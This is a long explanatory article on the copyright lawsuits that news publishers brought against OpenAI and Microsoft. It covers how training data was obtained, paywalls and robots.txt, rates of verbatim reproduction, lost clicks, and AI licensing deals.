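A judge who accepts that training on news articles is fair use may still care how OpenAI obtained them. The news organizations suing OpenAI say that crawlers copied articles from behind paywalls, that OpenAI ignored websites' terms of use, and that its software removed the names of authors and copyright owners. OpenAI denies bypassing paywalls and says that any loss of names was a by-product of cleaning up web pages.

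### How the articles reached OpenAI

Since 2007, Common Crawl has built its public archive with CCBot, a crawler, or program that saves web pages and follows their links to more. An AI company can get articles from the archive without visiting a newspaper's website. If CCBot saved the Marlow Falls story in 2019, OpenAI could have copied it from Common Crawl a year later, and the Times's server would have had no record of OpenAI.

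PPC Land reports that, according to the publishers, OpenAI built a dataset called WebText for GPT-2, expanded it for GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and used Common Crawl from GPT-3 onward. OpenAI also obtained the New York Times Annotated Corpus from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which supplies text to language researchers. The corpus contains more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007.

OpenAI says it used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' domains, while the publishers' experts contend that it trained on 6.3 million of the 10.8 million articles in the case. These claims could both be true, because a blocklist does nothing for models trained before OpenAI adopted it, and a filter that removes the Times's own site would miss a copy of the Marlow Falls story on another site. How much the blocklist helps OpenAI therefore depends on when the company began using it and for which datasets.

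### What robots.txt can and cannot enforce

Robots.txt is a text file in which a website's owner lists what each crawler may fetch. Two lines are enough to refuse ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches pages for ChatGPT's browsing feature:

```
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
Disallow: /
```

In a robots.txt file, the line "Disallow: /" asks a crawler to stay out of the whole site. Compliance is voluntary, because the file does not prevent a crawler from fetching anything. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, had ignored its robots.txt files, and it sued OpenAI under a federal ban on circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Stein (2025) dismissed that claim in *Opinion & Order*. He compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign and wrote that disregarding a request is not like decrypting a file or hacking into a computer. At that stage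 he had to assume that Ziff Davis's account was true, so he did not decide whether GPTBot had ignored the files.

Besides asking crawlers to stay away, a publisher can set its server to reject visits from a company's known internet addresses, which OpenAI calls a hard block. This stops crawlers that use those addresses, but it doesn't remove copies made earlier or prevent the company from getting copies from someone else's archive.

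Publishers have little ability to remove articles already in Common Crawl's archives. Its executive director, Skrenta (2025), wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that the organization cannot edit its archive files after publication without damaging them. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and blocks access to the old copies through its public search tools.

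When OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, the Times could not have refused OpenAI's crawler GPTBot by name, because OpenAI announced GPTBot only after it had announced ChatGPT-User in March 2023. The Times could have refused Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, but that would also have kept its articles from the historians and linguists who use Common Crawl.

### The allegations and OpenAI's answers

On October 23, OpenAI responded to the publishers' motion in a brief that PayAuthors summarizes. OpenAI answered some of the allegations more directly than others.

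| What the publishers allege | What OpenAI answers |
|---|---|
| Crawlers copied articles from behind paywalls | OpenAI did not bypass paywalls |
| OpenAI ignored the terms of use of the publishers' sites and of Common Crawl | It used Common Crawl's data subject to that archive's robots.txt policy |
| OpenAI obtained the Annotated Corpus under a license for non-commercial work only | It did not fine-tune GPT-3 on the corpus |
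| OpenAI's extraction tools were designed to strip copyright notices | The tools were meant to find usable text, and any loss of notices was a side effect |

#### Paywalls

The Times has had a paywall since 2011, but it is partial. The New York Times' *Third Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that registered users can generally read a limited number of articles before they have to subscribe. Some readers may therefore be able to read a story for free while others can't.

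In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, an investigation for The Atlantic, Reisner (2025) accused Common Crawl of supplying articles that publishers charge for. He found millions of articles from the Times and other publications in Common Crawl's archives, according to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*. Many news sites send a page's text before they check whether the reader subscribes, and Common Crawl's crawler saves the page without going through the check. Common Crawl's Skrenta denies that the organization goes behind paywalls and says its crawler does not log in to websites or evade restrictions.

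Reisner and Skrenta may be describing the same events. Reisner treats an article as paywalled if the publisher meant to charge for it, while Skrenta treats it as public if the site sent it to a visitor who had not logged in. Stein's reasoning about robots.txt partly supports Skrenta's view, since a crawler that only keeps what a server sends has not obviously disabled anything. But a paywall is a firmer barrier than a robots.txt request, and the ruling did not concern paywalls, which Ziff Davis rarely uses on its mostly ad-funded sites.

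OpenAI's denial may also be narrower than it sounds. A company could truthfully say that it bypassed no paywall even if it trained on an archive full of paywalled articles. The publishers also point to tools that outsiders built on OpenAI's platform, with names such as "Remove Paywall," but these provide little evidence of how OpenAI collected its training data.

#### Terms of use and the research license

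The Times's terms of service limit copying. The company says it lets search engines copy its pages to list them in results but has never let anyone use them for generative AI. Common Crawl's terms require its users to follow the terms of the sites it copied. Common Crawl's robots.txt policy, which OpenAI relies on, doesn't fully address those terms, because robots.txt governs whether a crawler may fetch a page, while terms of use also cover what may be done with the copy.

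The Times's terms of service may still be hard to enforce as a contract. In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had broken Genius's terms by copying lyrics, holding that federal copyright law displaced the claim. The terms are probably most useful to the Times as evidence that it did not consent.

The Annotated Corpus is a better example of an explicit limit, because its license restricted it to non-commercial language education, research and technology development. The publishers describe OpenAI's acquisition of the corpus without redactions. OpenAI denies using it to fine-tune (further train) one particular model. If OpenAI used the corpus only for non-commercial experiments, it may have kept to the license, but if the articles went into a product it sold, it would struggle to argue that it misunderstood what the Times allowed. Even then, the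 corpus could account for only a minority of the copying, since two-thirds of the Times works in the case date from before 1981.

#### What the redactions hide

The public cannot check much of this. In their September brief, the publishers list five stages of copying, but the public version blacks out every description of the fifth. OpenAI's full October brief is under seal, so the public can read OpenAI's statements about the blocklist and paywalls but not all of the supporting evidence.

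The two sides also dispute whether OpenAI was honest about its ability to search its training data. In September 2024 it told the court that it had no tools to do so efficiently. The judge then ordered a tightly controlled workspace where the plaintiffs could search for their works themselves. OpenAI had proposed setting it up in a single room in San Francisco. In a motion for sanctions in July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) said that an OpenAI witness had since revealed that the company could search the data and had already looked for the plaintiffs' articles. The key parts of the witness's testimony are blacked out. The New York Times (2026), reporting on its own case, quoted its lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, as saying that OpenAI had "lied" to the court.

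The motion was still pending in September. Most of the penalties the publishers want concern ChatGPT's answers, so winning the motion would not by itself prove how OpenAI collected the articles.

### Stripped bylines and copyright notices

A separate part of federal law protects copyright management information, which includes a work's title, its author's name and its copyright notice. The publishers have to prove that OpenAI removed this information intentionally and had reasonable grounds to know that the removal would enable or conceal infringement. The law sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If a court counted each article as a separate violation, OpenAI would owe at least $250 million for 100,000 articles.

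OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the extraction scripts searched for ordinary language, so a byline stored elsewhere in a page's code could be lost as a side effect. According to PayAuthors, the publishers reply that OpenAI designed its extractors to strip this information.

A 2026 Second Circuit decision favors OpenAI. Shutterstock, a photo agency, removed hidden data from every image that users uploaded, mainly to avoid viruses and the spread of personal information. The court ruled for Shutterstock because the agency had not removed the data for any reason connected with infringement. To distinguish their case from that one, the publishers need evidence that OpenAI wanted the notices gone, not just that it knew some would be lost.

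OpenAI also argues that it concealed nothing. Its expert examined 68 passages that the parties' experts had found among 108 million conversations and identified as verbatim copies, and concluded that the source of 63 would have been obvious to the user. OpenAI adds that if training is fair use, the missing notices could not have enabled or concealed infringement, because there was none.

Stein has already narrowed these claims. In April, the Southern District of New York (2025) dismissed the claim that Microsoft had removed notices, and claims that the defendants had distributed copies without them. But that December, he let Ziff Davis pursue a distribution claim alleging that OpenAI had published a sample of WebText containing the full text of hundreds of Ziff Davis articles without notices. OpenAI cannot defend a public sample by saying that nobody sees its training copies, so this claim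 could survive a ruling that training is fair use.

### Does leaving a page open mean consent?

Reisner quotes Common Crawl's executive director as answering critics, "You shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if you didn't want it there. OpenAI makes a more careful version of this argument, but only about Browse.

OpenAI's lawyers say that when the company announced ChatGPT-User in March 2023, it told website owners how to block it. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, on April 1, but the paper waited nearly a year before blocking the program. The Intercept blocked it in January 2024. OpenAI argues that it could reasonably take this inaction as permission, and it notes that the publishers use their own web scrapers.

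The company relies on a 2006 case in Nevada. Blake Field, a lawyer, put his writing online. He knew how to tell Google not to show stored copies of his pages but chose not to, then sued when Google showed them. The judge found that he had given Google an implied license.

The publishers reply that copyright is not an "opt out" system, and that they objected through their terms of use, by blocking crawlers and by suing. They have a closer precedent from Stein's own court, where another judge in 2013 rejected the same defense from Meltwater, a news-monitoring service that had copied Associated Press stories. She reasoned that the defense would make copyright owners responsible for preventing unauthorized copying. OpenAI says that Meltwater had offered no expert evidence about robots.txt, and that OpenAI's separate crawlers let publishers refuse one use while allowing another. That difference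 is real, but to accept the defense Stein would still have to find that silence can amount to permission.

The Times contacted OpenAI and Microsoft in April 2023 to raise concerns about its intellectual property, and it sued them that December, months before it blocked ChatGPT-User. Whatever its robots.txt file allowed in January 2024, OpenAI could hardly have believed that the Times had consented while suing it for copyright infringement.

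The argument also applies poorly to most of the alleged copying. By OpenAI's count, nearly all the disputed Browse copies were snippets from Bing, whose index Microsoft's crawler builds, so blocking ChatGPT-User would not have stopped them. To keep its pages out of Bing's index, the Times would have had to block Microsoft's crawler and lose readers who find its articles through ordinary search.

OpenAI has good reason not to extend the argument to training. The Times could not have consented in 2019 to a use it probably didn't know about, since OpenAI was getting the newspaper's pages from someone else's archive.

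### Would a paywall breach destroy the fair use defense?

In the Bartz case, Judge Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training was fair use but its library of pirated books was not, so a court can judge collection separately from training. Sag disagrees, arguing that where OpenAI got its material is not a separate use, though lawful access may be relevant to the fourth fair use factor, market harm.

OpenAI's objection to treating lost training fees as harm is much weaker for paywalled articles, because the Times was already selling access to them. But the size of the loss depends on whether OpenAI should have bought a subscription, which costs at most a few hundred dollars a year, or permission to copy an entire archive, which would cost far more.

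The headline of Davies and Guaglione's (2026) report for the trade publication Digiday, *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*, makes a stronger claim. The word "eviscerates" comes from Alan Chapell, who runs a privacy and technology consulting firm. According to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), an AI-drafted article that Abu-Fadel edited, he was talking about an OpenAI executive's remark on competition with publishers rather than paywalls. Chapell's only comment on paywalls was that deliberately circumventing them would be a more serious problem for OpenAI. Another lawyer told Digiday that the documents were damaging but not a complete game-changer.

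Precedent doesn't support the claim that breaching a paywall "eviscerates" a fair use defense. In 2004 the Second Circuit considered a case against a critic who had published parts of a secret training manual from NXIVM, a self-improvement group. He had got the manual from a former member who had promised to keep it confidential. The judges counted this against him, but they held that bad faith doesn't decide whether a use is fair and that he was still likely to win on fair use. The Supreme Court has since doubted whether bad faith should count at all.

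OpenAI could win on fair use and still face an expensive judgment if it were proven to have broken through a paywall, because the ban on circumvention is separate from copyright infringement. The Second Circuit wrote in 2001 that the ban concerns breaking through digital walls, not what people do with the material afterwards. But the digital-rights claim that OpenAI addresses in its September motion is about missing notices, not paywalls, and nothing public yet shows that OpenAI itself deliberately broke through a paywall.

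## Do AI answers replace reading the articles?

The fourth fair use factor requires Judge Stein to consider how OpenAI's products affect the market for the articles, regardless of how OpenAI obtained them. The publishers complain of three distinct harms. A chatbot asked about the Marlow Falls inspectors may repeat the Times's paragraphs word for word. It may paraphrase the findings so fully that the user no longer wants the article. Or a user who would once have clicked on a search result may never reach the Times's site, even if the chatbot's answer is thin or wrong.

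Verbatim reproduction is the easiest of these harms to challenge under copyright law, and it appears to be the rarest. Lost visits are much more common, but copyright only partly protects publishers against them.

### The examples in the Times's complaint

When the Times sued in December 2023, it attached an exhibit of 100 articles that GPT-4 had partly reproduced. The Times gave the model the opening of each article, and the model continued it, often for hundreds of words with few changes. The complaint itself featured a prize-winning 2019 investigation of reckless loans to New York taxi drivers.

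OpenAI called such output "a rare bug." In February 2024 it told the court that the Times had paid someone to "hack" its products, and that getting the results had taken prompts containing parts of the articles and tens of thousands of attempts. In its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI Defendants’ Partial Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the Times replied that it had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying. The dispute continued in March 2026, when OpenAI asked for the prompts behind the exhibit and for permission to question the Times's consultant, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026).

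OpenAI's objection is a good reason not to treat the examples as typical of what users see. It is a weaker answer to the claim that GPT-4 memorized the articles, because a model can't accurately continue a story for hundreds of words unless its parameters hold something close to the text. The prompts were also less strange than OpenAI suggests. A reader stopped by a paywall can often see an article's first sentences and could paste them into a chatbot, though there is no sign that many people do.

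Retrieval can produce longer copies. According to the Daily News group's complaint, on March 22, 2024, Copilot gave the entire text of a Chicago Tribune article published the day before, without a prominent link to the newspaper's site. The article was almost certainly too new to have been in the model's training data, so Copilot must have fetched it.

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

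OpenAI's expert searched a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations to find out how often ordinary users receive text copied from the publishers' articles. He found 24 verbatim reproductions, or 1.2 per million conversations. Because the count is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.8 per million. OpenAI says the publishers' experts, each searching for their own clients' articles, found between 0.02 and 1.1 per million.

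If ChatGPT handled a billion conversations a day, even a rate as low as 1.2 copies per million conversations would produce roughly 440,000 copies a year. But the longest passages that OpenAI reports were 29 and 43 words, too short to make anyone cancel a subscription.

The publishers say the sample is skewed. They first asked for 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and OpenAI objected to the cost. In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs say OpenAI then replaced about a tenth of the 20 million conversations in the sample, partly because it had kept deleting conversations after the court ordered it to stop. They also say the final sample contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT searched the web.

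The replacements alone probably don't explain the low count. If the 24 copies were spread evenly, about 22 came from the nine-tenths of the sample that OpenAI did not replace. If the conversations it replaced had contained copies at ten times the usual rate, they would have added 24, for a total of 46, or 2.3 per million. The larger uncertainty is about the billions of conversations that OpenAI had already deleted, and about businesses that use its models through their own software, whose conversations are not in the sample.

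The publishers may also suspect that OpenAI's filter against copied text lowered the count. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations from before it added the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Together with the sample, that makes 108 million conversations, apparently the set in which the two sides' experts identified 68 copied passages, or about 0.6 per million. The older conversations therefore do not seem to contain more copying. But the publishers say none of the older conversations used retrieval, which is where one would expect the longest copies.

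The count also depends heavily on what qualifies as a copy. Microsoft found that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot conversations, or 0.7 percent, shared at least 16 words with the publishers' articles (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims*). That rate is about 6,000 times OpenAI's rate for ChatGPT. By a stricter test, Microsoft counted 24 responses, coincidentally the same number as OpenAI. Sixteen matching words may just be a mayor's statement that every newspaper quoted, so the higher figure overstates the copying of reporters' own wording.

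OpenAI (2025) told the court in a letter that, before anyone had searched the sample, the publishers' expert expected between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of it to contain relevant answers. That would be 200 to 1,200 conversations. "Relevant" is a broader category than "verbatim," but the result was still low compared with what the publishers expected.

Both sides also tried to make the models repeat articles. OpenAI's expert asked about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. When he used prompts designed to extract text from 19 articles, he recovered 2.3 percent of their content on average. Experts for the Times, the Daily News group and Ziff Davis used more than 250 million prompts and versions of the models that the public can't use. By OpenAI's account, they recovered parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles and, on average, under 4.4 percent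 of the text of each.

In a 1,000-word article, 4.4 percent is 44 words. OpenAI points out that the plaintiffs in the Google Books case lost even though their experts extracted 16 percent of a book. But the Times alone has about 6 million articles in the case, and 2.6 percent of those would be more than 150,000. These tests suggest that memorization affects many articles but usually only a small part of each, which makes the 100 examples in the complaint unusual.

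The publishers want Wang and Stein to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample. They also want the court to treat it as established that ChatGPT's logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. If the court agrees, it could exclude the 24 copies from the case as a penalty for how OpenAI handled evidence, not because anyone had found a higher rate.

### "Largely substitutive, period"

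A chatbot can replace an article without copying any of its sentences, and some people at OpenAI and Microsoft thought theirs would. On September 17, 2026, the court unsealed a filing in which the publishers quote internal messages and testimony. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products posed an "existential threat" to publishers. He wrote that the products "are largely substitutive, period," and would become more so as they improved, according to Davies and Guaglione.

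Soon after the Times sued, Brent Hecht, Microsoft's director of applied science, wrote in an internal document that the company's approach to content had started a "doom loop" that would hurt both its models and the web. In his account, chatbots take readers from websites, the websites publish less, and the chatbots then have less to draw on. *Tech Companies’ Staff Knew Their AI Tools Posed ‘Existential Threat’ to Publishers* (Bruell, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report, also quotes him as saying that it was very unusual for a product to threaten "the economic foundations of its essential suppliers."

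Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that chatbots had "substituted" for visits to the source by giving people the information on the AI platform. An OpenAI engineer wrote that users "won't click" links, as Southern (2026) reports in *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer*.

Turley's remark is the most damaging, because he ran the product and had no reason to exaggerate the harm it did. Still, he was giving an opinion, partly about the future, and the publishers' lawyers picked these sentences from a very large record. The remark is good evidence that OpenAI foresaw the loss of readers, but weaker evidence that OpenAI set out to cause it, as Ross did when it advertised against Westlaw. Stein also cannot determine from it how many readers publishers have lost.

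"Substitutive" also means something different to a product manager than to a copyright judge. Turley may have meant that people who get what they want from ChatGPT don't look elsewhere. OpenAI argues that, under the Google Books decision, this does not count as substitution if they wanted facts. The Second Circuit held in that decision that some lost sales are not enough, and that the copying must have a "meaningful or significant effect" on the market for the work. In an earlier case, the same court said that the relevant market is for the plaintiff's expression.

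Someone who wants more than the bare facts, such as an account of how the Marlow Falls inspectors escaped notice for years, has a reason to read the investigation itself, which presents the documents and interviews in an order the reporter chose. An AI answer that retold the story in the same order, with the same telling details, would compete with the part of the article that copyright protects. The publishers' case on summaries would be much stronger if they could show that ChatGPT often produces such answers. The public evidence is mostly about exact copies and lost clicks, with little about close retellings.

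### How many visits are lost?

Microsoft itself has measured part of the effect by comparing click-through rates, the share of times people click a link they are shown, in Bing's ordinary search results and in Copilot. Davies and Guaglione report that the rates for the websites of the Times and the Daily News group were 83 to 93 percent lower in Copilot. Rijo (2026), in *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%*, puts the largest drop slightly higher.

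If people clicked a Times link in Bing 10 times for every 100 times they saw it, a drop of 83 percent would leave 1.7 clicks, and a drop of 93 percent would leave 0.7. Drops this large are strong evidence that Copilot's answers send far fewer readers to newspapers than Bing does for each link displayed.

The number of visits the Times lost also depends on how many searches Copilot replaced, which the comparison does not show. Suppose Bing displays Times links 1,000 times and produces 100 visits. If 200 of those searches move to Copilot, where only 1.2 percent of displayed links get a click, the Times receives 80 visits from Bing and about 2 from Copilot, a loss of 18 percent. If nobody would have typed the 200 Copilot questions into a search engine, the Times keeps its 100 visits from Bing and gains about 2.

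People also use the two products differently. Many type "New York Times" into a search engine just to reach the home page, and almost all of them click, but few would ask a chatbot for that. These searches raise Bing's click rate and make the drop look larger than it would if people asked both products the same question about the news.

Microsoft told Stein that there is "no evidence of market substitution" and that publishers can opt out of having Copilot use their pages, according to MLex's *Microsoft moves for judgment against news publishers' US copyright claims* (2026). The first claim is hard to reconcile with Nadella's testimony unless Microsoft means "market substitution" in the narrow copyright sense. Publishers can opt out, but that doesn't stop Copilot from answering the same question with a rival's report of the same facts.

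OpenAI has better evidence. It hired the economist Avi Goldfarb, who used data on individuals to test whether starting to use ChatGPT changed how often they visited the publishers' websites. He found no effect for the Times, the Daily News group or Ziff Davis. He had too little data to follow individual visitors to The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting, so he looked at their overall traffic and again found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his analysis but did none of their own.

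Goldfarb's finding and Microsoft's can both be true. Most people use ChatGPT largely for things other than news, and a loyal Times reader may still go straight to the Times app. But Goldfarb was working for OpenAI, and the public brief does not show how small an effect he could have detected. If his study could not distinguish a 3 percent loss from zero, it could have missed a loss worth a good deal of money. His results may also understate today's effect if they rely on early data, since OpenAI offered web browsing mainly to paying customers until 2024.

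The publishers reply that OpenAI bears the burden of proof. They also cite Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare's chief executive said that by June 2025, OpenAI was collecting 1,500 pages for every visitor it sent back, compared with 18 for Google. The ratio shows how few visitors publishers get in return for being copied, but it is a poor measure of lost readers, because OpenAI could double it by collecting twice as many pages without changing its answers.

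#### Studies of Google's AI summaries

Independent research on clicks mostly concerns Google, which is not a defendant but puts AI summaries above many of its search results. The Pew Research Center studied the browsing of 900 American adults who had agreed to share it. In March 2025 they made almost 69,000 Google searches, and about 18 percent produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent of those without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of the visits that had one.

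Pew observed people's searches but did not control who saw a summary. Google shows summaries more often for full questions, which a sentence or two can often answer, so some of those searches would have led to fewer clicks even without a summary. Google called the study's method flawed. A randomized test avoids the problem of comparing different kinds of searches because chance decides who sees a summary. PPC Land mentions one in which Google's summaries cut clicks to publishers by 39.8 percent.

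| Comparison | Fall in clicks | What 10 clicks per 100 would become |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot and Bing, for Times and Daily News sites | 83–93% | 0.7–1.7 |
| Google searches with and without an AI summary (Pew) | about 47% | 5.3 |
| Randomized test of Google's AI summaries | 39.8% | 6.0 |

The randomized result is the best evidence that AI answers cause people to click less, rather than just appearing in searches where people would have clicked less anyway. The larger drop for Copilot makes sense because Google keeps its links just below the summary, while a chatbot's answer is the whole response. Only about one in twenty links in Pew's study led to a news site, so its figures for searches in general may not hold for news.

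### Why the Times is still growing

The Times added about 420,000 digital-only subscribers in the third quarter of 2026, which one might not expect if AI answers were taking many of its readers. It now has 13.76 million subscribers, 13.22 million of them digital-only, according to *The New York Times stays on track to reach 15 million subscribers* (Owen, 2026). To reach its goal of 15 million by the end of 2027, it needs about 250,000 more each quarter.

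OpenAI cites this growth in its defense. The growth is good evidence that chatbots have not yet done the Times serious financial damage, though it doesn't rule out a smaller loss.

The Times is also unusually well protected, because it sells more than news and many of its readers come to it directly. But its product-review site, Wirecutter, depends more on people searching for advice about what to buy. Owen notes that AI is reducing Wirecutter's search traffic and that the site is looking for new sources of income. Even so, the Times reported higher revenue from Wirecutter's referrals that quarter.

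A newspaper that relies on advertising has less protection from a drop in search traffic than one that relies on subscriptions. Suppose the paper in Marlow Falls gets half its visits from search engines, and AI summaries cut those by 40 percent. It loses 20 percent of its total visits and probably a similar share of its advertising income in the same month. The Times might lose the same share of search visits and keep every current subscriber, although it would reach fewer potential subscribers.

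The evidence from the other News plaintiffs is mixed. Ziff Davis, whose sites rely heavily on advertising, increased its revenue by 3.5 percent in 2025, and OpenAI notes that the company did not list generative AI as a material risk in that year's annual report. In August 2026, however, Ziff Davis reduced the value of its health media business in its accounts by $54.8 million as advertising revenue fell. Advertising can fall for many reasons, so this does not prove that AI was responsible. OpenAI's figures for the Daily News group, The Intercept and the Center for Investigative Reporting are mostly blacked out, as is the publishers' own expert's description of the Times's traffic since ChatGPT's release.

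The Times's subscriber figures are therefore weak evidence of how AI affects local papers and sites that depend on search, and OpenAI can't use them to show that chatbots are harmless to journalism. Other publishers' troubles don't prove that the Times itself has suffered a loss, but they may still matter in court, because under the fourth fair use factor judges also consider what would happen if every AI company did what OpenAI and Microsoft do.

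### Does harm from retrieval count against training?

If Stein accepts OpenAI's argument that pretraining and web browsing are separate uses, much of the evidence about lost readers will be irrelevant to whether training was fair use.

For news that broke after a model's training ended, it makes sense to separate the effect of training from that of web search. Suppose OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without any news articles but still let it search the web. Asked about this week's hearing on the Marlow Falls inspectors, ChatGPT could fetch a report and give much the same answer, and the Times would lose the same visit. If OpenAI had trained it on every Times article but never added web search, it could not describe the hearing at all. The Times loses the visit because ChatGPT fetches the report, and the publishers' own argument that the models didn't need news to generalize makes it harder to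 blame the training.

Some harms come from training. The 100 examples in the complaint appear to come from the model's memory of old articles, and so would a detailed answer about a 1975 investigation that ChatGPT gave without searching. But copies from memory seem to be rare and short, and OpenAI says there is no evidence that people use ChatGPT to learn what the old articles reported. If Stein accepts the theory of market dilution, it would add another harm from training.

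The publishers can argue that nobody would use the retrieval feature without a trained model to write the answers, so training helped build the product that takes their readers. The Third Circuit reasoned this way about Ross, though Ross's software, unlike ChatGPT, had only one use.

Of the unsealed remarks, one by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, best supports the publishers' link. He wrote that OpenAI's models were "particularly good at predicting text of news articles" and "very good at any news task." Predicting text is what pretraining teaches, whereas Turley was describing finished products. However, if OpenAI's engineers only noticed that skill after training, Brockman's remark adds little to the evidence about why they wanted news.

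In their motion for summary judgment, the publishers challenge retrieval and copied answers only in Microsoft's case, because they say those claims against OpenAI must wait for a decision on sanctions. The Copilot click data is therefore most useful to them against Microsoft. But OpenAI has filed its own motion asking Stein to declare its retrieval lawful. To oppose it, the publishers need evidence about ChatGPT's effect on readers, and Goldfarb's study is hardest for them to answer on that question.

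## How much would AI companies pay, and who would gain or lose?

Several AI companies already pay for news, before courts have decided whether they must. The prices are low compared with what publishers spend on reporting. Amazon reportedly pays the Times an amount equal to about 1 percent of the Times's revenue, and one data broker sells web pages to AI developers for a tenth of a cent each. A loss in court could cost OpenAI and Microsoft far more, because US law sets a minimum award for each work a defendant infringes.

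### What the known deals pay

The Times announced its agreement with Amazon on May 29, 2025. It was the newspaper's first deal with an AI company for its content, according to Axios' *NYT reaches AI licensing deal with Amazon* (2025). Amazon pays $20 million to $25 million a year, according to the Wall Street Journal report in To Vima's *Amazon to pay New York Times at least $20 million a year*. In return, Amazon may train its models on Times articles and share summaries of them through its voice assistant, Alexa. The deal also covers NYT Cooking recipes and sports coverage from The Athletic, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Seals $20 Million AI Deal With Amazon*.

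Amazon's payment equals between 0.8 and 1 percent of the Times Company's 2024 revenue of about $2.6 billion. Subscriptions are a more useful comparison. In the third quarter of 2026, the average digital-only subscriber paid about $32 for the quarter, or $127 a year, so Amazon's payment equals what 157,000 to 196,000 subscribers pay in a year. The Times added more than twice that many in that quarter. If Alexa's summaries led 1.5 percent of digital subscribers to cancel, the Times would lose money on the deal.

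Licensing existing articles costs a publisher almost nothing. Rob Kelly, who hosts the show Media & the Machine and once sold magazine articles to databases such as LexisNexis, calls this income "gravy, highly profitable." In The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026), Kelly argues that News Corp's $50 million a year from OpenAI may exceed the profits of most of its publications.

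*Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of deals and lawsuits published by the trade publication Press Gazette. Few of the deals have a public price.

| Publisher and AI company | Reported price | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| The Times and Amazon | $20–25 million a year | Training and summaries |
| News Corp and OpenAI | $250 million over five years | Use in OpenAI's products |
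| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | Use in Meta's AI products |
| Reach and Amazon | Varies with usage | Use in Amazon's Nova models and Alexa |
| Folha and OpenAI | Undisclosed | Ended Folha's lawsuit |

Even the published prices are hard to compare. News Corp owns The Wall Street Journal and many other newspapers, so the $50 million for its content covers a much larger collection than the Times's. Tobitt notes that publishers also commonly get to use the AI companies' technology to build their own products, so the cash may be only part of what they receive.

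The Brazilian newspaper Folha de S.Paulo settled its suit against OpenAI in 2026 by signing a commercial agreement, shortly after it announced a separate deal with Google. The Times could end its case the same way, but without a known price, Folha's settlement can't be used to estimate how much the Times could get.

### From training to answers

Kelly has logged 99 licensing deals, beginning with a $100 million deal between the Times and Google. Kelly thinks the Times sued OpenAI quickly because it had already licensed its work to Google and knew what it was worth. Axios reports that the Times's first AI deal was with Amazon. If that is right, the Google deal must have been mainly for other uses, and Kelly's list extends somewhat beyond AI.

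The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. By September 2026, Kelly counted training as the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals, with retrieval catching up. The shift away from training is probably real, but Kelly's figures do not show how large it is, because a deal can include training without emphasizing it.

In *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, Pachal (2026) explains that nobody wants to build a system to pay for training data that a court might soon declare free. But a company that wants to answer questions about today's news also needs new articles every day, so a publisher that can block the company's software can sell it access whatever the court decides about training.

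Some publishers may prefer that AI companies send them customers rather than money. Yelp's agreement with OpenAI includes a button that lets someone looking for a plumber request a quote within an AI answer. Kelly told The Media Copilot that the Times and OpenAI would probably end their lawsuit with a similar deal that let ChatGPT users buy the newspaper's games, recipes and subscriptions. If such a deal brought the Times 200,000 more digital subscribers at the current average price, the newspaper would earn slightly more from them than Amazon pays it.

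### How marketplaces set a price

A publisher without a large contract can charge for each article instead. TollBit, one of the first companies to offer this, directs AI companies' crawlers to a page where they can pay the publisher's price or leave. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) reports that more than 7,000 sites have installed TollBit's technology. The internet company Cloudflare began offering the same "pay per crawl" system in 2025.

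In July 2026, Cloudflare switched to "pay per use," in which an AI company pays only when an article contributes to an answer. Its first partners were Ceramic.ai and You.com. Google and Microsoft are testing similar systems. Cloudflare is also working on a way for publishers to accept, decline or negotiate when a buyer wants their content.

The change matters because chatbots discard most of what they fetch. The research company AirOps studied more than 548,000 pages and found that about 15 percent of what ChatGPT retrieved made it into its final answers. If AI companies fetched the Marlow Falls investigation 100,000 times in a month at a tenth of a cent per crawl, the Times would receive $100. At that 15 percent rate, pay per use would cover only 15,000 of those fetches, and the Times would have to charge two-thirds of a cent for each to earn the same amount.

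Pay per use is also harder for a publisher to check. The Times can count the requests that reach its own servers, but only the AI company knows which articles its model used. A page can influence an answer without appearing among the sources. Pachal cites a study of 1.4 million prompts that found ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit for background on topics but rarely credits it. If payment depends on visible citations, publishers will be paid too little for articles that supply background.

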